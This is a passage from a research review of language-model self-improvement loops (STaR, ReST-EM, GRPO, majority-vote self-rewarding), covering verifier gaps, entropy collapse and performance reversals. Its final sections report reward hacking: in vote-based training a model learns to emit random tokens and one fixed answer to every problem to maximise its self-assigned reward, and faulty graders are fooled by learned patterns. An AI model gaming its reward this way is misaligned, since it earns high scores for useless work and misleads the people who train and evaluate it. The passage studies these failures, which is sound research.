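STaR checks only final answers, so it accepts more bad reasoning on multiple-choice questions than on arithmetic. With five options, a model that guesses will be right 20% of the time, and simple tricks such as matching related words raise this to about 30%. The reasoning before a lucky guess then becomes a training example. One accepted solution was for a question about where a small dog would bark after a squirrel ran home. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was "tree".

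Hints can make this problem worse. In some experiments the model saw hints during training and learned that the hinted answer was always right. When asked where Billy had been waiting for his wife to arrive from France, it explained that people wait for flights at airports, then answered "train station", the answer in the key. In preliminary experiments for *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) also found that hints led to many more solutions with right answers and wrong reasoning, so they left hints out of their method.

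The clearest sign of compounding errors in STaR appeared when the model sampled with more randomness, which made it more likely to reach a correct answer despite bad reasoning. On arithmetic, the written working drifted into nonsense during training and the model stopped improving. Solutions with bad working had matched the correct answer key, and the model had learned from them. This looks a lot like the effect of a biased judge on a self-judging loop, though Zelikman and colleagues describe the result only briefly and give no figures for the share of bad reasoning in each round.

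In the main CommonsenseQA run, the model's reasoning seems to have improved with training, so it wasn't just getting more answers right by luck. Twenty crowdworkers compared explanations of correct answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanations higher (p = 0.039).

### ReST-EM by round

Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind scaled up this kind of loop with a method called ReST-EM, using PaLM 2 models. In each round the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, or 64 programs for each of 2,342 coding problems from APPS. The method discarded solutions that didn't match an answer key and programs that failed a set of tests. It kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training data, then fine-tuned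 the original model on them.

On MATH, most of the improvement came in the first round. The larger PaLM 2 model reached 41% in the second round and 41.9% in the third. To test whether extra rounds helped only by adding data, Singh and colleagues also ran a single round with three times as many solutions per problem, which gave 40.3%. The later rounds therefore seem to have done more than add data, presumably because the improved model wrote better solutions. But the differences are small, and Singh and colleagues didn't repeat the runs. In another test, training on 4,000 questions gave a slightly worse result than training on 2,000, which they took as a possible sign of variation between runs.

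On APPS, the second round made the model worse on new problems, though its accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Its scores also fell on HumanEval, a separate coding test. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH. A model can overfit to a few thousand problems even when every solution it trains on is correct.

Each round started from the original model, so the decline could not have come from parameter changes accumulating over earlier rounds. When Singh and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's model, as the self-rewarding loop does, APPS scores were similar but HumanEval scores were substantially lower. This is direct evidence that carrying the parameters forward can reduce performance even when the grader is correct, although the reduction appeared only on a test outside the training task.

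### What later work with verifiable rewards changed

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because developers have moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, an answer key or a set of program tests determines the reward, and the model updates after every batch of samples. It was central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

One of the oldest algorithms for this is REINFORCE. When an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ earns a reward $r$, it changes the model's parameters in the direction

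$$r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

which makes the answer more probable in proportion to its reward. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the correct answers produce the entire update. A problem that the model always solves still pushes its parameters as hard as ever, even though there is nothing left to learn from it.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt. It replaces the reward of answer $i$ with an advantage

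$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the group. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If 15 are correct, each of them gets only 0.26 and the single failure gets −3.87. GRPO also limits how much any one update can change the model's probabilities. When every answer in a group is right, or every one is wrong, the standard deviation is zero and, as *Know What You Know* (2026) explains, implementations set the advantages to zero. A problem that the model never solves therefore teaches it nothing, just as in STaR.

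*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined what this kind of training adds by comparing models trained by GRPO on GSM8K and MATH with their base models on six mathematics benchmarks. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. As training went on, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

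With 128 attempts, lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. The same pattern appeared on coding problems, where passing all the tests by guessing is nearly impossible.

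The grader never rewards a wrong answer here, so the loss must have another cause. One likely cause is that some correct solutions are too rare to sample reliably. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers contains no correct one about 85% of the time, and GRPO then gets no training signal from that group. Updates from other problems change the same parameters and can make the rare solution even rarer, with nothing to counteract the change. This would also stall improvement, because new gains depend on finding solutions that the model doesn't yet produce reliably.

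Singh and colleagues found no such loss. Their trained model beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Their method, ReST-EM, ran for only a few rounds, restarted from the base model each round and limited the number of solutions per problem, all of which may have preserved variety. The newer algorithms usually train for much longer and keep updating the same model.

Researchers often call this narrowing "entropy collapse". Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different outputs, so it can fall while accuracy is still rising. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) notes that studies of GRPO-style training consistently report this collapse. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists several competing explanations, including the reuse of old samples and premature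 confidence at a few important points in the reasoning.

A model's entropy falls when it stops writing wrong answers, so some loss of variety is just learning. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) separates this from a loss of variety among good answers by looking only at correct, validly reasoned solutions. If $H$ is the entropy of the model's choice among methods of solving a problem, its effective number of methods is $e^{H}$. A model that uses four methods equally often has an effective number of 4. If it comes to use one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the number falls to about 1.2. The rare methods are still possible, so it can take hundreds of attempts to detect the difference.

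Yue and colleagues found that a model can gain new ways of reasoning by learning from a stronger teacher. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses this approach by finding problems at or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, adding guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then returning to reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. A correct grader can identify a good solution but can't supply one that the model never writes, so the method adds guidance from outside the loop. The results are therefore consistent with those of Yue and colleagues, despite the paper's title.

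### A rise and fall in 200 steps

Training with program tests can also end in an apparent collapse. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, used REINFORCE to train Qwen-2.5-7B on competitive programming problems. The reward depended on whether a program passed all its tests. In a single run, the model's pass rate rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps and then fell almost to zero by step 200.

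The measured pass rate was the reward itself, so its fall can't be reward hacking of the kind seen in majority-vote runs. Lin thinks continued training narrowed the model around brittle patterns and overwrote its general coding ability. This is plausible given the other evidence of narrowing, but the main experiments tracked only the pass rate, not diversity.

Lin then split training into ten campaigns of up to 20 steps, each starting from the model that the previous one produced, and compared ways to prevent the decline. The early-stopping rule carried forward the best checkpoint from each campaign and ended the next campaign three steps after the point at which the previous one had peaked, with a minimum of 8 steps. These are the average scores after ten campaigns for the 7-billion-parameter model:

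| Training method | Final pass@1 | 95% interval | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5.2% to 18.3% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1% to 28.0% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 15.7% to 25.1% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0% to 28.1% | 3 |

Early stopping and GRPO each gave nearly twice the score of plain REINFORCE, but combining them didn't help on average. One of the three combined runs was at about 33% after nine campaigns and fell to zero in the tenth. GRPO didn't remove the drop within campaigns. The average campaign ended 16.5 points below its peak with GRPO, compared with 17.6 points with REINFORCE.

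The untrained model scored 25.0% on the held-out Python problems that Lin uses as a reference, higher than every average in the table. On this evidence, the interventions limited the damage from training but did not produce lasting improvement. Early stopping may work largely because it trains the model less and leaves it closer to where it started.

The measurements are also very noisy. At each step, the pass rate came from 16 programs written for one randomly chosen problem, so it could rise or fall sharply just because the problem was easier or harder. The highest of 20 noisy readings will usually be well above the last one, even if the model hasn't changed. Lin found that 78% of the average drop within a REINFORCE campaign happened in a single step and interpreted this as a sudden collapse, but a switch to a harder problem would look the same.

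In one test, Lin resumed training from the model at step 50, near its peak, and from the model at step 150, after its fall. The runs ended with pass rates of 81% and 0%, respectively, which Lin presents as a stark contrast. But their average pass rates over the resumed training were 27% and 24%. If the model at step 150 had lost its ability to write working programs, the averages should have been further apart.

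Results also depended on the test set. After five campaigns of plain REINFORCE, the model averaged 12.3% on one held-out set, where a frozen model with 32 billion parameters scored 37.7%. On another held-out set, the trained model averaged 41.5% and the frozen model scored 34.2%.

Penalising divergence from a reference model didn't solve the problem. In three consecutive campaigns of 50 steps, plain REINFORCE ended at 6%, 75% and 22%, while REINFORCE with a divergence penalty ended at 7%, 10% and 8%. Lin attributes this to the penalty tying each campaign to the damaged model it had started from.

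The evidence for the rise and fall comes from a few runs with small models on one kind of task. Qwen-2.5 with 3 billion parameters showed a similar pattern and averaged 4.9% after ten campaigns of REINFORCE. In Lin's only run with Google's Gemma-3-4B, the model went from 0% to 32.8% and back to 0% within 20 steps. It is reasonable to conclude that REINFORCE can make a model worse at a task even with a sound grader. How suddenly and how often the collapse happens remains uncertain.

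### Replacing a correct grader with a faulty one

The grader still matters. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with graders that make systematic errors, and finds that some errors cause a plateau and others a collapse that longer training can't reliably overcome. In runs that had levelled off, replacing the faulty grader with a correct one on one step in ten removed most of the effect, and the model learned more slowly instead of stalling.

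Collapsing runs needed the correct grader much more often. Occasional use slowed the decline only slightly, but using it on every second step prevented the collapse. The model still learned the pattern that fooled the faulty grader, but included it alongside correct reasoning. The faulty grader then accepted every answer, good or bad, so all the useful training signal came from the correct grader.

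## Measuring generation and judging separately

A self-judging loop can stall because the model judges badly, which can't happen when the grader is always correct. Researchers therefore need to measure the generator and the judge separately, and comparing benchmark scores before and after a round doesn't do this. *Mind the Gap*, by Song and colleagues, measures before any training how much a model's judgements improve its answers.

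### What a benchmark score mixes together

A score can rise after a round because the judge picked out better answers for the model to learn from, or because the model learned to present its answers in the format the benchmark requires. On GSM8K, strict scoring marks a correct number wrong unless it follows a set phrase such as "The answer is". Longer answers can also raise scores, as in the Mistral-7B replication of self-rewarding.

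A benchmark score may also stay level or fall when the judge selects better answers but fine-tuning damages the model in some other way. A flat score could therefore mean either that the judge added nothing useful or that fine-tuning cancelled the benefit.

### The generation-verification gap

Write $J(f)$ for the average quality of the answers that a generator $f$ produces. In mathematics this is just its accuracy. A judge $g$ then scores the answers, and a rule turns each score into a weight. With a yes-or-no judge, accepted answers get a weight of 1 and rejected answers get 0. Write $f[w_g]$ for the generator's answers after this reweighting. The generation-verification gap is

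$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w_g]) - J(f)$$

In a self-judging loop, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. If 50% of its answers are correct and 55% of the answers it accepts are correct, the gap is 5 percentage points.

A model that is 99% accurate can't have a gap above 1 point, however good its judge. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible and then averages over questions. Raising accuracy on a question from 40% to 55% gives a gap of 15 points and a relative gap of 25%, because accuracy could have risen by at most 60 points.

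The gap also sets a minimum for what one round should achieve. Suppose the model after training, $f_{t+1}$, matches the quality of the filtered answers to within some training error $\varepsilon$:

$$|J(f_{t+1}) - J(f_t[w_g])| \le \varepsilon$$

The new model's quality is then at least $J(f_t[w_g]) - \varepsilon$. By the definition of the gap, $J(f_t[w_g])$ equals $J(f_t) + \text{gap}(f_t,g)$. Substituting this and subtracting $J(f_t)$ gives

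$$J(f_{t+1}) - J(f_t) \ge \text{gap}(f_t,g) - \varepsilon$$

With a gap of 4 points and a training error of 1 point, a round should add between 3 and 5 points. If the model gains much more than the gap, the extra must have come from something other than the judge's selection.

### An illustration with odds

The following numbers are invented to show how a loop's progress depends on its judge. Suppose the judge keeps a share $a$ of correct answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones, and that training reproduces the filtered answers perfectly. If a share $p$ of the answers was correct before the round and $p'$ is correct after it, then

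$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{a}{b} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $a/b$. A judge that keeps 80% of correct answers ($a = 0.8$) and 40% of wrong ones ($b = 0.4$) doubles the odds. The table compares a judge whose ratio falls over the rounds with one whose ratio stays at 2.

| Round | Fading ratio | Accuracy | Fixed ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
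| Start | | 50.0% | | 50.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 66.7% | 2 | 66.7% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 71.4% | 2 | 80.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 71.4% | 2 | 88.9% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 66.7% | 2 | 94.1% |

The loop keeps improving the model if judging skill stays fixed. If that skill fades, improvement stops when the ratio reaches 1, and filtering makes the model worse once the ratio drops below 1.

The ratio can fall even if the judge never changes. Suppose the judge accepts every correct answer, always catches the mistake in half of the wrong answers, and never catches it in the other half. The first round removes all the wrong answers that the judge can catch, which raises accuracy from 50% to 66.7%. The judge accepts every wrong answer that remains, so its ratio is now 1 and the loop stops improving accuracy.

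Rearranging the formula shows what a gap of zero can mean:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

The gap is zero if the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, because then $a-b=0$. It is also zero if the model's answers to a question are all right or all wrong, because then $p(1-p)=0$ and there are no right answers to separate from wrong ones. The size of the gap doesn't distinguish between these two very different problems.

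A shrinking gap also doesn't prove that the judge is getting worse. With the ratio fixed at 2, the gap in the table falls from 16.7 points in the first round to 5.2 in the fourth only because fewer errors remain, while the relative gap rises from 33% to 47%. Both measures therefore depend on the generator's accuracy as well as the judge's skill.

### How the gap depends on the method of judging

Song and colleagues measured the gap for 21 base models on GSM8K, with 128 answers to each question. They used base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions, to avoid confusing the model's own abilities with the effects of that training. These are the gaps, in percentage points, for the larger Qwen-1.5 models under three methods of judging:

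| Parameters | Accuracy | Probability of "Correct", top fifth kept | Reasoning, then yes or no | Knockout tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 7.4 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | −5.6 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | −2.0 | 3.1 | −1.0 |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 4.8 | 3.6 | 6.4 |

The 14-billion-parameter model would lose 5.6 points if it kept the answers it rated most likely to be correct, but gain 3.2 points from a tournament. The gap therefore depends on both the model and the judging method, and when one method gives a gap of zero, another might still be useful. In Qwen-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, keeping only answers that passed two different judges gave a gap of 7.7 points, compared with 5.3 and 2.8 when the judges were used separately.

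Asking the same judge again may help less. When Song and colleagues sampled 64 verdicts on each answer, the larger models nearly always gave the same verdict each time. Their mistakes were therefore mostly systematic, like the errors in the illustration that the judge never catches.

Song and colleagues also report that with some methods, including scores from 1 to 10, the relative gap grows steadily with the computation used to train the base model. Their results mostly fit this, although the gap falls from 6.9% to 5.5% between the 4-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-1.5. But some of the growth would occur even if judging skill stayed the same, because larger models are more accurate. With yes-or-no judging, the relative gap was 14.1% at 7 billion parameters and 21.8% at 72 billion. Putting the two models' average accuracies into the odds formula gives ratios of about 1.18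 and 1.22. This calculation is rough because it ignores differences between questions, but it suggests that the larger model was only slightly better at sorting its own answers.

### The gap over several rounds

Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters in a loop, using answers to GSM8K questions that each model had generated and accepted itself. Each model reasoned about an answer before giving a yes-or-no verdict. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for all four sizes. On the harder MATH problems, the loop levelled off within four rounds.

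With multiple-choice judging, which uses the probability of the word "Correct", the 7-billion-parameter model's gap was already near zero after one round. Song and colleagues connect this with the way multiple-choice judging pushes accuracy towards 0% or 100% on many questions, after which further filtering has little effect. Reasoned verdicts instead improve accuracy slightly on most questions.

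The experiment also shows why measuring the gap is useful. After the first round, the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models were more accurate than the filtered answers they had trained on. Song and colleagues attribute the extra improvement to formatting, because the difference between strict and lenient scoring disappeared at the same time. However, their instructions told the yes-or-no judge to reject any answer without the required phrase, so some of the first-round gap could also reflect selection for format. Measuring the gap therefore reduces the effect of formatting without fully removing it.

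As the loop progressed, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$. Song and colleagues suggest that the judge failed to recognise rare correct answers, so the model settled on wrong ones.

They tested this by changing the judge and keeping the same generator. Pass@k no longer fell at large $k$ when the judge was an answer key, but it still fell when the judge was the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5. This is good evidence that judging errors contributed to the loss of correct answers, and that a better but imperfect judge was not enough to prevent it. But the result comes from one small model on one set of problems. A faulty judge also can't be the only cause, since Yue and colleagues saw the same fall with a correct grader.

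Song and colleagues consider the loss of diversity a likely reason for the stall, but the gap could also be near zero because the judge can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones, even if the answers still vary. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) describes a similar slowdown with equations. Runs of three or four rounds are too short to show whether a collapse would follow. Measuring $a$ and $b$ on the same questions in each round would show more directly which part of the loop had failed.

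### Why better generators are harder to judge

In a self-judging loop, the generator and the judge change together. Song and colleagues separated them by pairing different models within the Llama-2 family and within the Qwen-2 family. With the other model held fixed, the gap was larger for more capable judges and smaller for more capable generators.

A stronger generator leaves less room for improvement, which would shrink the gap even if its mistakes were just as easy to spot. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, ran a test that avoids this problem. They used 14 open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o as both generators and judges, on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Where possible, each judge saw four correct and four incorrect answers to a problem from each generator. This let them measure judging separately on right and wrong answers,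 without the results depending on how often the generator was right.

As the generators became stronger, the judges caught a much smaller share of wrong answers and accepted only slightly more of the correct ones. In the odds formula, $b$ rises much faster than $a$. For example, if a judge went from keeping 90% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones to keeping 92% and 70%, its ratio $a/b$ would fall from 2 to about 1.3.

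This is evidence that a judge can become less accurate because the answers it judges have changed. But the comparison is between different models, and a single model's answers may not change in the same way over training. Models that were better at solving problems were also generally better judges, so a judge that learns along with the generator could keep up to some extent. This relationship was not noticeable on the easiest problems, and on hard problems it depended on a threshold of ability.

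Judges were less likely to accept a correct answer when the problem was hard, but how often they caught wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. This fits the explanation for falling pass@k at large $k$, since the correct answers a judge is most likely to reject are the rare ones to hard problems.

Zhou and colleagues found that using a stronger judge didn't always help. With strong generators, and on very easy and very hard problems, GPT-4o sometimes offered no more benefit than Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and neither improved the answers much.

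### Trivia and Sudoku

Self-judging depends on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding it. This may not be true for trivia, because a model that doesn't know a fact has little basis for checking it. On 3,610 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, Song and colleagues found that filtering models' answers by their own judgements raised accuracy by less than 1 point and sometimes lowered it. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters answered 41.5% of the questions correctly, and filtering added 0.3 points.

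Sudoku seems like a much better candidate, because checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated numbers. Song and colleagues used 288 puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid, each with one solution. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of them, and filtering raised this by 17 percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 2.1% and gained nothing from filtering.

Only the largest models made substantial gains, but not all of them did. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters went from 1.7% to 7.2%, while Llama 3 of the same size lost half of its 1.6%. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters had an accuracy of 0.86% and a gap of −0.86 points, which means that its judge rejected practically every correct solution. A particular model may be unable to check Sudoku solutions even though they are easy to check in principle. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had seen many examples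 of people checking mathematics during training but few of people checking Sudoku.

### Results from newer models

These experiments used base models from 2024 or earlier, and the clear relationship with size didn't always hold for versions trained to follow instructions. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, which could change how much separate judging helps.

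Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured a judge's benefit as the share of accepted answers that were correct minus the share of all answers that were correct. This is close to the generation-verification gap for a yes-or-no judge, but it pools the answers to all questions. Suppose a model always gets one question right and another wrong, and its judge accepts only the right answers. The pooled measure shows a gain of 50 percentage points, even though filtering can never produce a correct answer to the second question. To test the measure in practice, Lu and colleagues had models resample, up to ten times, until a judge accepted an answer. The predicted and actual improvements were closely related.

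Models gained least from judging their own answers. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 still improved somewhat, but Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, the two families with the strongest reasoning, gained almost nothing. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that self-judging improves with scale. Lu and colleagues propose that the stronger models already check their work while solving problems, which leaves little for a separate judge to correct. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1–2% of the older families' answers.

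The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation across four families. A direct test would be to prevent a model from checking its work and measure whether the gap returns. Comparisons of Qwen models before and after reasoning training give some further support. The training improved accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. It also made the models more likely to accept their own wrong answers and reduced the benefit of self-judging.

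The same models became better judges of answers from other families. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards familiar reasoning, since judges accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled the judge's own. The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of similarity from that of the generators' ability, because strong models may also judge other families well when those families include many weaker generators, whose mistakes are easier to catch.

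The differences between tasks were more consistent. Judging helped more on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions about science, common sense or general knowledge. The study's results therefore match those of Song and colleagues on trivia, but they show little benefit from self-judging in the strongest models.

It is also uncertain how large a model has to be before it can improve itself. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model often turned correct solutions into wrong ones when it revised them. Models with 12 billion parameters or more came closer to what they could achieve with correct answers supplied. But models with only 1.5 billion or 3 billion parameters have improved in other experiments, so any threshold probably depends on the task and the model family.

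Puzzle difficulty also mattered in the same 2026 study, which used Knights and Knaves puzzles. In these, each person either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver must work out who does which. Training on its own judgements improved a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles with two or three people, but the model did not learn to solve puzzles with six to eight. This kind of training can therefore improve a model on problems near its current ability and stall before it reaches harder ones.

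### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a substantial gap between generating and judging answers to factual questions, which seems to contradict the trivia result. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, by showing them only statements of each fact, in ten wordings. They then tested whether the models could produce the answer and whether the models could tell a correct answer from an incorrect one.

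In every model family, the ability to recognise a fact appeared before the ability to recall it. When the models later learned unrelated facts, recall dropped sharply, while recognition declined more gradually and levelled off higher.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models by asking about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones, for an average of 84%. Guessing would average 50%, so the 84% overstates how well the model recognises correct scores. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect judgement scores 100, it would be 68. More reasoning didn't close the gap between generating and recognising the right score.

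Davidson and colleagues gave the model a correct answer or a wrong one prepared for the test, while Song and colleagues had it choose among its own answers. By the odds formula, accepting 80% of correct answers and 12% of wrong ones would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. But a model can't select a correct answer that it never produces. Its own mistakes may also be harder for it to reject than prepared ones, because it produced them as plausible answers. Large gains in recognition therefore don't imply that a self-judging loop would improve, and Davidson and colleagues didn't test such a loop.

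They also found that changing the answer a model generates doesn't necessarily change which answers it accepts. After they replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. Commercial models showed a similar effect on questions about weekly music charts, where they were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position in a nearby week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. If this happens in a self-judging loop, a model could learn to generate a better answer in one round but still accept the old mistake when judging.

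### Self-improvement reversal

The gap measures whether judging improves the average answer, but the average can rise while a model gets worse in other ways. *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) calls this "self-improvement reversal". The study trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions about everyday life, mathematics and programming. The first round used solutions supplied with the datasets. In later rounds, the models learned from their own answers by fine-tuning on correct ones, by DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect ones, or by alternating the two.

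These training loops used an answer key, not the model's own judgement, to determine which answers were correct. Pass@1 generally rose for four or five rounds, then levelled off or fell slightly. Mistral-7B rose from 61.8% after the first round to a best of 72.8% on GSM8K, and from 11.6% to 17.6% on MATH.

To find out whether the model had learned to solve new problems, Wu and colleagues collected the test problems that a later version of Mistral-7B got right and the first-round version got wrong. They gave the first-round version up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them at least once, which suggests that training had mainly made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. This evidence is weak for the multiple-choice questions, where 64 guesses among five options will almost always include the right one, but more convincing for mathematics and programming.

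The variety of Mistral-7B's answers also fell from round to round. Correct and incorrect solutions both became more alike in wording and meaning, and mathematical solutions used fewer distinct equations. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' finding that an answer key prevented the fall in pass@k. Pass@k doesn't measure how many ways a model has of reaching correct answers, so a model can still reach as many of them while its solutions become more similar.

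Finally, Wu and colleagues trained the model on GSM8K and tested it on algebra problems from MATH, to see whether the improvement carried over to unfamiliar problems. Accuracy on the algebra problems fell with repeated fine-tuning and with the alternating method. It rose with DPO alone, but the gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest problems widened. They interpret this as a gain on simple problems that sacrifices performance on complex ones.

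The gap could have widened even if the model got better at hard problems. The measure subtracts accuracy on the hardest level from accuracy on the easiest, then divides by accuracy on the easiest. If accuracy rose from 60% to 75% on the easiest level and from 15% to 16% on the hardest, the measure would rise from 75% to about 79%.

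## Long runs in which the model's own vote is the reward

Loops in which the model writes its own grades have rarely run for more than four rounds. Training on majority-vote labels is easier to continue, because a program can count the votes and the model learns from the same samples it votes with. Researchers have run it for hundreds of steps, and sometimes for about a thousand. Most runs on large sets of problems end in collapse.

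### What a vote can teach

He and colleagues work out what voting does to a single question. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives its most common answer, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. If the model trained on one vote until it reached the optimum, the new probability $p'$ would satisfy

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

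This has the same form as the odds formula for a judge that filters answers, but here the odds rise for the most common answer, whether or not it is right. Real training takes only a small step towards the optimum before the model votes again.

As an invented example, suppose a model is trained on ten questions with two possible answers each. It initially gives the right answer with probability 0.6 on six of them and 0.4 on the other four. Each update doubles the odds of the answer the model gives more often, and the model samples enough answers that the majority vote always selects that one.

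| Updates | Average reward | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The reward climbs to its maximum while pass@1 rises by only 0.08. Pass@8 falls by 0.39, because the model stops giving the right answer to four questions that it used to be able to solve within a few tries. More voting can't bring those answers back, because the updates stop once all the samples agree.

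A vote over many samples from the untrained model would also have scored 0.60. On these questions, training makes a single sample as good as the original vote and then stops helping, so pass@1 should plateau in this example but not fall. Pass@1 can fall well below its peak only if the vote changes on some questions, or if training on some questions damages the model's answers to others.

### A peak after 400 to 600 steps

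In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own votes and compared it with the same model trained on true answers. At each step the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. The training algorithm was a variant of REINFORCE that compares each solution's reward with the average for its problem. The three training sets were 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 from past AIME competitions, and 17,398 competition problems from the DAPO collection. The researchers tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC problems and averaged the three pass@1 scores.

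Training on the model's own votes roughly doubled the base model's score at its peak, whichever problem set was used. With the MATH and AIME problems, it matched the best results from training on true answers. With DAPO, it matched training on true answers at first, then peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and deteriorated. Its peak was about 75% of the score eventually reached by the model trained on true answers, which was still improving slowly.

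One pass through DAPO takes almost 1,100 steps at 16 problems a step, so the decline began before the model had seen any problem twice. Overfitting to repeated problems, a possible cause of ReST-EM's decline on coding problems, can't explain this one. Vote training on MATH also collapsed, but only after more than two passes.

As accuracy on DAPO fell, the model's self-assigned reward and its divergence from the base model both jumped. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found that the model was writing an essentially random string of tokens and then giving the same final answer to nearly every question.

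A model that gives the same answer to every problem earns the maximum reward. The average reward on a problem is the share of solutions that agree with the vote, which can't exceed 1. If the model always answers 7, all 32 solutions agree and each earns a reward of 1. A model that solved every problem correctly would earn the same. On hard problems, repeating one answer is much easier to learn than solving the problem, and once the votes are unanimous, the reward no longer favours any change.

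The divergence penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, was too weak to prevent this. If 40% of the solutions to a problem agree, switching to a fixed answer raises the average reward by 0.6, which outweighs the penalty for any divergence below 600.

The takeover could start with problems on which the model's answers are widely scattered. If 32 attempts give almost 32 different answers, a default such as 0 or 1 might win the vote by appearing only three times. Training would then make that default slightly more likely on other problems too, so it would win more votes. Right answers differ from problem to problem, so they don't reinforce each other. This account is speculative, but it would explain why the harder DAPO problems led to an earlier collapse than MATH.

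### Conditions that prevent or delay collapse

Shafayat and colleagues repeated the DAPO training with fixed labels, taken from votes the base model had cast before training began. Training stayed stable, and performance was comparable to that of the original method. The fixed labels contained all the base model's voting mistakes, so wrong labels alone were not enough to cause the collapse. The labels also had to change as the model changed. A model that gave the same answer to every problem would get little reward under fixed labels, because they differ from one problem to the next.

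Performance also depended on the difficulty of the problems. When the model trained only on the easiest third of DAPO, performance held up over three passes, which is about as many steps as one pass through the full set. This worked whether the researchers chose the easy problems with an answer key or by how strongly the base model's votes agreed. Accuracy was comparable to that from training on true answers with all of DAPO.

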